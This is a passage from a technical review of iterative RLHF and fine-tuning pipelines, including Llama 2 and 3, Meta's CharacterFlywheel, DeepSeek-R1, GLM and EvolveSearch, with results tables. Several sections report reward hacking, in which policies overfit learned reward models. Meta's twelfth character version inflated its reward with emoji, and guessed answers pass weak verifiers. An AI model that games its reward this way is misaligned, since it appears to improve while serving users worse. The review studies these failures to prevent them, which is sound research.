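or 42% of what the second round's were worth. Each new batch would have to be as large as all the earlier ones together to keep the gain constant. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat grew about 45-fold over the project, which may have postponed the flattening. More data can't be the whole explanation, though, if methods that kept the amount constant flattened too.

Progress can also slow because few easy improvements remain. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model over several rounds to rewrite mathematical proofs, using preferences between its own attempts. The model peaked in the second round by one measure and in the third by two others, and later rounds brought no gain or made it worse. The researchers think the model had already learned the most common and useful kinds of rewriting. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar pattern in agents that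 learn to reach agreements over several turns. Once they nearly always reached an agreement, only the quality of the deal could improve, and performance could level off or slip slightly within four rounds. Both projects kept the best checkpoint instead of assuming it was the last one.

### A chatbot retrained fifteen times

In a commercial product, gains can continue for much longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team retrained its reward models and built a new rejection sampling dataset from recent conversations. It then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this and other data, applied DPO to a small set of preferences, and finished with reinforcement learning. The sequence is close to the one Meta used earlier for Llama 2-Chat, with newer methods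 in place of PPO.

Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to its predecessor between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. These small gains added up, and the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. The reward models had predicted somewhat larger gains, with win rates of 53.6% to 57.6% over the previous version.

After the launch, Meta tested eight more versions on randomly chosen users for a week each. It measured how regularly people used the characters ("breadth") and how much active users engaged with them ("depth"). Seven of the eight versions did better than the model they were meant to replace. The fourteenth version had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, so there was no sign that improvement flattened after three rounds.

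However, these figures measure use, and people may use a chatbot more without getting better answers from it. The process also kept changing. New image features contributed to the gains in the ninth and tenth versions, and some of the selected training responses came from models with 405 billion parameters. The results show that a team can keep improving a product by repeating this cycle with new data and new ideas, but not that the cycle keeps working by itself.

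The twelfth version was the exception. Its breadth barely changed and its depth fell by 2.9%, although its win rate against the previous version was 70.7% under the reward model for user conversations, far higher than usual. Under a reward model for internal test conversations, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the first reward model. One symptom was a sharp increase in emoji. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, and treat a rate above 65% or a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning.

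The next three versions brought engagement gains again. If each version started from Llama 3.1, as the description of the training suggests, later versions did not inherit the twelfth version's weights, and its faults could reach them only through its conversations and selected responses, which the team could filter. The recovery fits Wolf and colleagues' finding about restarts, though Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after the failure.

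Meta's reward models show why fresh comparisons matter in such a cycle. The model trained on data up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on that month's comparisons of fixed conversations, but only 57.2% accurate on October's. After the team added three more batches, the newest reward model was at least 73.5% accurate on every batch. Pooling the batches therefore improved accuracy on new responses without reducing it on old ones.

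### When retraining preserves an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can reinforce a policy's exploitation of reward model errors, even though new comparisons should expose it. The policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns, but the usual policy gradient treats the current reward model as fixed. If the policy keeps writing responses that the reward model overrates, these fill the next training set, and a reward model too simple to represent true quality may continue to overrate them.

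They derive a correction to the reward. In its simplified form, for a reward model r that learns a true quality U directly by minimising squared error, the policy maximises

r(x, y) − γ × (r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × s(x, y)

where γ sets the strength of the correction and s measures how strongly the response's score depends on the reward model's weights. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Since U is unknown in practice, they estimate the error from the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the old reward model probably overrated it and the new one may still do so.

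In a small simulation, the standard method approached the best solution and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity. The simulated reward model learned only from the 50 most recent samples, whereas a developer who pools preferences would keep many more.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the correction on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in one of the few experiments to combine repeated best-of-8 fine-tuning with a continually updated reward model. Another language model compared the final policies on 817 questions. The version that estimated the error from successive reward models won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that used the simulated judge to help select responses won 440 and lost 256, but a developer with human annotators wouldn't have that information. The experiment shows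 that the correction can help a little, but not that ordinary repeated best-of-8 fine-tuning collapses, because the researchers didn't report the policy's quality after each round.

### Skills the reward model doesn't measure

A policy can improve on the prompts used for RLHF while getting worse at other things, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. The third version of Llama 2-Chat, for example, lost some of its ability to rhyme. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023) measured this tax during repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning. The experiment started with OpenLLaMA-3B after SFT. Each iteration sampled responses from the current model and fine-tuned it on those with the highest reward, as in RAFT.

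As the reward rose, the model became steadily worse at translating French into English and at reading comprehension. Its performance on common-sense questions first improved and then declined. The model would have appeared to improve continuously if judged by reward alone. The researchers did not collect new human judgements, so part of the rise in reward could have been overoptimisation.

Several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights, all preserved skills at the cost of some reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave nearly the best trade-off, and averaging only the lowest layers improved both the reward and the other skills. Mixing in old pretraining data was less effective on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old data as RLHF data. Wolf and colleagues used the same weight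 averaging for their blended start, but it only partly repaired the policy. Weight averaging may be better at protecting old skills than at undoing severe overoptimisation.

Meta's characters lost skills too, even though the team included Llama's own post-training data to protect them. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Nie and colleagues used as a baseline, and 66.6% compared with 86.0% on a programming test. But most benchmark scores stayed level or rose between the second and seventh versions, so the loss mostly did not build up as it had in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where each iteration continued from the last. Restarting may explain some of the difference, although the models, data and goals were also very different.

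Forgetting also depends on how current the training samples are. Lambert describes research, known as "RL's Razor", which found that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than SFT because it trains on the policy's own current responses. This keeps each update close to what the model already does. Negative weights on bad responses made no noticeable difference. Rejection sampling fine-tuning should therefore cause less forgetting if the developer resamples often, but Lin and colleagues found that resampling in every iteration didn't prevent forgetting altogether.

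### Keeping the samples and discarding the weights

Restarting from the SFT model removes the damage from PPO but also the gains. Rejection sampling is a possible compromise. The developer could sample responses from the PPO policy, fine-tune an earlier set of weights on the best of these and the best from earlier rounds, and start the next PPO run from that model. The examples would carry over the gains, while side effects such as falling entropy and lost skills would be discarded with the PPO weights. This is an inference from the evidence on restarts and forgetting, and no study has yet established it for RLHF with a learned reward model.

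Whether selection removes a fault depends on how the reward model scores it. Suppose 20% of the PPO policy's responses share some fault, and the developer keeps the best of ten:

| Effect of the fault on the score | Share of selected responses with the fault |
|---|---|
| Always makes a response lose to one without it | 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million |
| None | 20% |
| Always makes a response beat one without it | 1 − 0.8^10, or 89% |

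Overoptimisation produces responses with faults that the reward model scores too highly, so selecting samples with the same reward model would concentrate those faults. The developer should first collect comparisons of the PPO policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, then choose the samples.

Fine-tuning the earlier weights on responses from a policy that has moved far from them may also cause more forgetting. Those responses are off-policy for the earlier weights, so training on them loses the protection against forgetting that "RL's Razor" describes. Choosing samples that the earlier model could plausibly have generated might reduce forgetting, but it would also exclude some of what the policy learned through PPO.

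According to *SIRI* (2025), one family of iterated methods generates each dataset with the current model but fine-tunes the base model on it. In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of fine-tuning earlier weights after reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a verifier. In each cycle, they ran 200 steps of DAPO and kept correct answers from throughout the run, but only to problems that the policy had solved less than 10% of the time. They then fine-tuned the weights from before the 200 steps on these answers. The next cycle started from the result, so the weights carried between cycles never directly inherited a reinforcement learning update.

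They compared three cycles with 600 uninterrupted steps of DAPO. The figures below average three benchmarks and leave out a fourth, which the researchers had used to choose the best checkpoints:

| Model | Accuracy of one answer | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.7% | 47.9% |
| Uninterrupted DAPO | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Three cycles with restarts | 33.3% | 49.9% |

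The restarts added 1.6 points to the accuracy of single answers and 6.6 points to the share of problems solved at least once. The second gain matters more for the next rejection sampling step. The restarted model also failed on fewer of the problems it had solved earlier. The uninterrupted run peaked on the validation problems at about 300 steps and collapsed at about 750.

These results support the idea that fine-tuning on correct samples can preserve much of what the policy learned through reinforcement learning, but they don't show that going back to earlier weights was necessary. Zeng and colleagues didn't fine-tune the final DAPO weights on the same answers, so the improvement could have come from the fine-tuning itself or from the focus on hard problems. They also selected answers with a verifier, not a learned reward model. DeepSeek used a similar restart to train its reasoning model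 DeepSeek-R1, but on mostly verifiable tasks.

A direct test would start with one PPO run that had begun to overoptimise. After retraining the reward model on new human comparisons, the researchers would select one set of responses and fine-tune three models on it: the SFT model, the policy from just before PPO and the policy from the end of PPO. A second copy of the SFT model, fine-tuned on randomly chosen PPO responses, would separate the effect of selection from the effect of imitating a stronger policy. All four models would then go through another PPO run of the same length.

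The inference would be stronger if the models with earlier weights matched the third model in human preference, kept more of their other skills and gained more from the second PPO run. If people still strongly preferred the third model, the selected responses would not have transferred what the policy learned through PPO. Repeating the selection with the old reward model would show how much of the benefit depends on collecting new preferences first.

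## The same alternation with other updates and with verifiers

After Llama 2-Chat, several developers kept the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning, and followed it with an update that also uses bad responses. Meta replaced PPO with DPO for the second update in Llama 3. DeepSeek and others kept a policy gradient method, usually GRPO, but used a verifier instead of a reward model for most of the rewards.

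### DPO in place of PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without scoring any new responses. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a response's reward is β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. A developer can therefore put the policy itself into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

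loss = −log σ(β × [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the policy in this setup as a "hidden reward model" because its log-probabilities indicate which response is better.

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 5 nats and lowers the rejected one's by 5. The bracket is then 10, so σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss would also be 0.31 if the chosen response's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 12, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO can therefore make a preferred response less likely.

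Like PPO, DPO explicitly lowers the probability of bad responses, but it trains on a fixed set of responses without sampling new ones, as in rejection sampling fine-tuning. If the policy starts producing a new kind of bad response partway through DPO, nothing corrects it until annotators see the next round's responses, so fresh preference data probably matter even more than with PPO.

### Llama 3

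Meta's Llama 3 models went through repeated rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

The rejection sampling step changed little from Llama 2-Chat, though Meta now published K. For each prompt from the human annotation, the team sampled between 10 and 30 responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The samples usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, but sometimes from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill. For coding prompts, for example, the team used a separate model with extra training on code. This guards more directly against a repeat of Llama 2-Chat's decline in rhyming ability, because when one version gets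 worse at a skill, the team can use a different model to generate the next version's training examples for that skill.

Meta trained the reward model on all the available preference pairs but ran DPO only on the latest batches. This makes sense because a reward model has to recognise old mistakes, while DPO adjusts the probabilities of the responses in its pairs and gains little from ones the policy no longer generates. For both purposes, Meta discarded pairs that annotators had rated as nearly equal, the kind that Llama 2's reward models had predicted least accurately.

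The reward model alone did not filter the data well enough. In the early rounds, the selected data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Meta also scored the quality of training examples with both the reward model and a Llama model prompted to rate them. The two often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if its reward model score was in the top quarter or the Llama model put it in the top group. The reward model cut-off compares scores between prompts, which is risky because those scores can have arbitrary offsets from one prompt to another.

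Meta at first filtered its code data strictly, keeping only responses that earlier Llama 3 models had marked as both correct and well written. This lowered benchmark scores, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. The team fixed this by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve when trained on its own generated code, and sometimes got worse. The 8B and 70B models did improve when trained on a larger model's data. The team then added a check based on running the code. Llama 3 wrote solutions and unit tests for about a million generated problems, and the pipeline ran both. When a solution failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. The team fine-tuned only on dialogues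 that passed every check, and repeated the process over several rounds. A model's own samples become useful training data when an external check separates the good from the bad. This is consistent with the control experiments with ReST, where imitating unselected samples barely helped.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, and published scores after every stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO and no SFT. The training ran for 10,400 steps on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and a program checked the answers. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its solutions were hard to read and occasionally mixed English with Chinese.

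The team then built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

1. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept correct and readable ones, and had DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style. Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand of these examples produced a checkpoint called Dev1. Developers call such data "cold-start" data, since it gives the policy a starting point for reinforcement learning.
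2. GRPO on verifiable problems turned Dev1 into Dev2. A small extra reward encouraged the model to reason in a single language.
3. Dev2 wrote several solutions to each of a larger set of problems, and the team kept only correct and readable ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on everything. The result was Dev3.
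4. A second GRPO run of 1,700 steps, on both verifiable problems and general requests, produced DeepSeek-R1.

The scores below cover competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competitive programming (Codeforces), precise instruction-following (IF-Eval) and open-ended requests judged by GPT-4 (AlpacaEval 2.0):

| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
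|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1, after cold-start SFT | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2, after the first RL run | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3, after SFT on selected samples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, after the second RL run | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is the most informative for alternation. DeepSeek trained Dev3 from the pretrained model, carrying over Dev2's outputs but not its weights, yet Dev3 scored slightly higher than Dev2 on all five tests. Selected samples can evidently transfer nearly everything a policy learned from reinforcement learning, at least when there are hundreds of thousands of them and a verifier does most of the selecting. The comparison is confounded because stage 3 also added new problems and other kinds of data.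 DeepSeek didn't report fine-tuning Dev2 itself on the same examples, so the benefit of returning to the base model remains unknown.

Training for readable reasoning left DeepSeek-R1 weaker than R1-Zero on two tests. Its score fell from 75.8% to 71.5% on the science questions and from 88.1% to 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small cold-start dataset. Two more stages of reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning between them, recovered the loss on AIME but not on the other two tests.

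DeepSeek describes the second RL run as mostly improving general helpfulness, with only marginal gains in code and mathematics. The AlpacaEval score did rise by 25.5 points, its largest gain in any stage. But the Codeforces rating also rose by 283, compared with 153 in the first RL run, so reinforcement learning could still improve coding after a round of fine-tuning.

Making the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, much as Meta had fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 models on its 70B model's answers. Lambert notes that Alibaba followed the DeepSeek-R1 recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models.

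Some of the settings would have been unusual in 2023. DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty never kept the model close to its starting point. In the first RL run, it set the clip threshold ε to 10, compared with 0.2 for Llama 2-Chat. A token's probability could rise to 11 times its old value before clipping removed its contribution to the gradient. The lower limit of 1 − 10 never applied, since a probability ratio cannot be negative. The team found that lower thresholds cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher ones risked instability.

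### Feeding RL outputs back into the starting data

Other pipelines repeated DeepSeek's third stage in a loop. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained a model this way to search the web and fix software. The team fine-tuned a model on cold-start data, then ran reinforcement learning until progress stalled or a set number of steps had passed. It then replaced the cold-start responses with responses from the RL-trained model, trained a better starting model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

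The team fine-tuned on finished transcripts because it is a quick way to reach a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which is slow on tasks where an agent may take dozens of actions before it earns a reward. The paper gives no scores for each cycle, so it provides little evidence of how much each one added.

Zhipu also used selected samples to merge skills. It trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the base model on millions of examples, including selected outputs from all three experts. To select them, Zhipu removed repetitive or cut-off responses, checked answers by program where possible, used reward models for subjective questions, and confirmed that tool-using transcripts had reached the right final state. Finally, it trained the merged model with reinforcement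 learning.

As at Meta, training on hard prompts helped more than training on easy ones. When Zhipu discarded the half of its prompts that had the shortest responses, scores in mathematics and science rose by 2% to 4%. Sampling four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%.

The loop can also run with a learned reward model. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for images and video whose developers sampled new responses to the cold-start prompts after each RL run. They replaced an existing response only if the reward model scored the new one higher. Like Meta's pooling of samples from old versions of Llama 2-Chat, this keeps earlier responses that the current policy can't improve on. However, responses that the reward model overrates also accumulate in the training data, because they are hard to displace.

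### Three cycles of EvolveSearch

In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared such a loop with reinforcement learning alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web. Each cycle used 8,000 new questions and GRPO with 16 attempts per question. An attempt earned half a point for the correct format and another half for a correct answer. A larger Qwen model judged correctness by comparing the answer with a reference.

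After each RL run, the researchers selected transcripts for fine-tuning. They dropped any with a reward below 0.7, which left only correct answers in the right format. For each question, they kept the transcript with the most searches. They added these to the pool from earlier cycles and took the 2,000 with the most searches. Fine-tuning always began from the original model, and the fine-tuned model became the starting policy for the next RL run.

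The control, RLSearch, simply continued reinforcement learning on the same questions with the same settings. The figures are average accuracy on four question sets like those used in training and three unfamiliar ones:

| Cycle | RL only, familiar | EvolveSearch, familiar | RL only, unfamiliar | EvolveSearch, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 74.2% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 75.1% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
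| 3 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 53.2% | 53.7% |

The first cycle had no earlier transcripts to train on, so the two methods were presumably identical and their small differences due to chance. By the third cycle, RL alone had declined on the familiar questions while EvolveSearch was still improving. The 2.4-point gap between them is modest, and nearly half of it comes from one of the four question sets. The 0.5-point gap on unfamiliar questions is well within the margin of error.

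Zhang and colleagues highlight an average improvement of 4.7 points over the best previous system, DeepResearcher, which was trained with a different reward based on word overlap with the reference answer. The average gain over their own RL-only control was 1.6 points across all seven question sets, and this is the better estimate of what the fine-tuning steps contributed.

Three judges that had played no part in training also rescored the answers. From the first cycle to the third, accuracy on the familiar questions rose by 2.0 points according to the judge used in training, but by only 1.1 according to DeepSeek-V3, 0.9 according to a version of GPT-4o and 1.1 according to Grok 3. About half of the apparent improvement may therefore be specific to the training judge. These three judges did not rescore the RL-only control, so it isn't clear how much of its 2.4-point deficit would remain under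 them.

In a separate test, increasing the fine-tuning data from 4,000 to 16,000 transcripts did not improve final accuracy on the familiar questions, which stayed between 75.2% and 75.6%. The researchers' preference for transcripts with many searches led the trained models to search more often with each cycle, even though the reward gave no credit for extra searches. A selection rule can therefore teach a habit, just as a biased reward model can.

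### What a verifier fixes

An exact verifier removes most of the causes of reward-model drift. A correct answer to a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1 in every round, so the scale never shifts and no prompt has its own offset. The checking program stays accurate when the policy writes in a new style, as long as it can still find the final answer. Annotators become less certain as the policy improves and they have to choose between two good responses, but the program doesn't have this problem. DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit them in long RL runs, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. With no reward model to retrain, a developer can run thousands of steps between changes to the data.

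The problem prompts are now the ones the policy has outgrown. GRPO learns only from a prompt whose responses earn different rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

If a model solves a prompt with probability p on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.95 and 8% when p is 0.99. Most of the computation on easy prompts is therefore wasted. For this reason, Zhipu switched partway through its reasoning RL to problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. In tests on a smaller model, accuracy kept rising after the switch, while it levelled off in a run that stayed with moderate problems. The Keye-VL developers filter their prompts again before each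 new RL run, keeping those that the latest starting model solves only some of the time.

Dropping the easy prompts can lower performance, though. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and a KL penalty. When they removed the questions the model always answered correctly, its average score fell from 55.1% to 52.8%. Those questions produced no reward signal, but the KL penalty still applied to them and stopped the model from getting worse at easy questions. Zhipu used no KL penalty in its reasoning RL, so prompts that the model always solved would have had no such effect.

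A verifier also does not keep the policy's responses varied. To maintain variety, Zhipu raised the sampling temperature whenever the average reward levelled off. It periodically tested a range of temperatures and chose the highest one that lowered accuracy by no more than 1%.

A verifier can't correct what it doesn't check. R1-Zero's mixed-language solutions passed every test of correctness, so selecting correct answers would have left their share roughly unchanged. DeepSeek had to add a separate reward and a separate filter for language mixing. The check can also be weak. If a policy truly solves 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it answers 40% correctly, and half of the "correct" solutions in the fine-tuning data contain reasoning that didn't lead to the answer. DeepSeek used multiple-choice science problems with four to eight options, and excluded mathematical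 proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine.

Many tasks have no exact verifier, so over-optimising a learned reward model is again a problem. For general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs, in which DeepSeek-V3 rather than people chose the better response. When DeepSeek optimised against this model for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. It therefore introduced preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second RL run. This is early stopping, the same protection Meta relied on in 2023. DeepSeek did not report retraining the reward model on the policy's newest responses.

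### Is one pass enough?

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that many results favoring a closer mix of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning over fine-tuning first rested on a faulty comparison. Several groups had reported such results in 2025.

The fault was in widely used training software. To save memory, developers often split a batch into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before updating the weights. In one common configuration of DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimiser. A second bug, in another library, gave equal weight to pieces with different numbers of tokens. Both bugs weakened the SFT models that researchers used as baselines. Fixing them raised the SFT model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%.

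Limozin and colleagues then compared plain SFT followed by GRPO with five mixed methods. The table includes two of these. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on problems the model can't solve, and SRFT combines both losses in every batch. The mathematics averages cover six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama:

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Other subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B |
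|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6% | 59.2% | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 56.2% | 15.6% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |

SFT followed by RL clearly outperformed the mixed methods in mathematics, though SRFT did better on other subjects. On the Qwen model, even the version with 50 RL steps beat every mixed method in mathematics, with less than half the computation of ReLIFT. On Llama, RL after SFT began with an average training reward of about 60%, while ReLIFT never got above 30% in 500 steps. These training curves suggest that finishing SFT first helps because RL has few correct solutions to learn from when the policy rarely solves a problem.

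The comparison is weaker evidence against alternation than it may seem. The ReLIFT figures come from a single run for each model, and the SRFT figures come from its developers' own paper. More importantly, all the mixed methods started from a model without prior SFT. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that mixing might still help after a proper SFT stage, which is where a second round of alternation would begin.

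Their supervised data also came from a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model that wrote the solutions to all 46,000 problems. A teacher can supply solutions that the policy never writes, which selecting from the policy's own samples cannot do. The large gain for Llama, which had seen little mathematical reasoning in pretraining, is therefore evidence for learning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Supervised training beforehand helped much less in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the model learned from its own correct answers.

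Chen and colleagues found a case where the head start did harm. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 34,000 image-based problems with long worked solutions, and combined this with GRPO in several ways. The solutions came from a related model that had itself learned from 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the researchers kept the shortest correct one of eight samples. Average scores on five benchmarks were:

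| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| SFT only | 51.4% |
| RL only | 55.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4% |
| Interleaved, with SFT only on unsolved problems | 53.6% |
| Gradual shift from SFT to RL | 54.9% |
| SFT on samples from the RL model, plus long solutions to unsolved problems | 54.0% |
| Average of the SFT and RL models' weights | 54.3% |

No combination beat RL alone. SFT had taught the model to write responses more than ten times as long, which helped with hard questions but hurt with easy ones. The later RL run didn't undo this. Reducing SFT from four epochs to one made no difference.

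The effect of SFT by itself helps reconcile the two studies. In the mathematics study, it produced a far better starting policy. In the vision-language study, it raised the average by about one point and worsened the model's style on easy questions, which make up much of these benchmarks. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is worthwhile if it adds ability that would be hard to gain through reinforcement learning, and a developer can check this by testing the fine-tuned model first.

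The second-to-last row of the table is the closest to DeepSeek's third stage. Fine-tuning on 230,000 correct responses from the RL model, along with long solutions to problems it couldn't solve, produced a model whose average score on four of the five benchmarks was within half a point of the RL model's. On the fifth, MMStar, the score fell by 3.8 points and responses became about ten times as long. Although the long solutions were about 5% of the data, the model also used their style on questions that didn't need it.

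### One loss for both steps

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the line between the two steps is a matter of convention. The method samples N responses to each prompt and minimises the ordinary SFT loss, weighting wrong responses by zero and correct ones by 1/p̂, where p̂ is the share that were correct. Written examples enter the same batch with a weight of 1.

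The weighting also settles how much hard prompts should count. On average, a prompt that the policy solves with probability p gets a total weight of

1 − (1 − p)^N

A problem's weight is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of N samples solves it, where p is the chance that a single sample does. With one sample the weight is p, as in a plain policy gradient, so a problem solved half the time counts ten times as much as one solved 5% of the time. With 16 samples their weights are nearly 1 and 0.56, so the first counts less than twice as much as the second.

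In this framework, alternating between rejection sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning switches abruptly between sources of data. Song and colleagues instead blend the sources and change the proportions gradually. They report better accuracy for the same compute than with separate stages, more problems solved at least once, and less loss of earlier abilities. Some of this evidence comes from a very small model (124 million parameters) trained from scratch on logic puzzles. The result is in some tension with that of Limozin and colleagues, although Song's method includes the early imitation that the mixed methods lacked. It starts with ordinary pretraining and adds worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

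### Distillation on the student's own samples

Zhipu has since moved away from its earlier loop, at least for preserving skills. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company trained its next model with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general requests. To keep each stage from erasing earlier skills, it used a method it calls on-policy cross-stage distillation.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher model's. When training runs in stages, the teacher would be a checkpoint from an earlier stage that was still strong in the skill the student might lose. In fine-tuning on selected samples, the student instead copies text that another checkpoint wrote.

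The student trains on its own responses, so it should keep the protection against forgetting that "RL's Razor" describes. It also gets a signal for every token, including those in its mistakes, without needing a value network to estimate it.

Selecting samples still has an advantage over this kind of distillation, because a verifier or reward model can discard the teacher's bad responses. The student may then end up better than its teacher, as Dev3 did in DeepSeek's pipeline. Distillation by itself only trains the student to match the teacher. It also needs the teacher's probabilities throughout training, whereas a file of selected responses can be used to train any number of later models.

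GLM-5 alone doesn't show that the field has changed course. *CharacterFlywheel*, also from 2026, still fine-tuned every version of Meta's AI characters on selected samples. Meta had no verifier for a good conversation and needed to pass on the best responses from several models at once. Fine-tuning on selected samples still works well in such cases.
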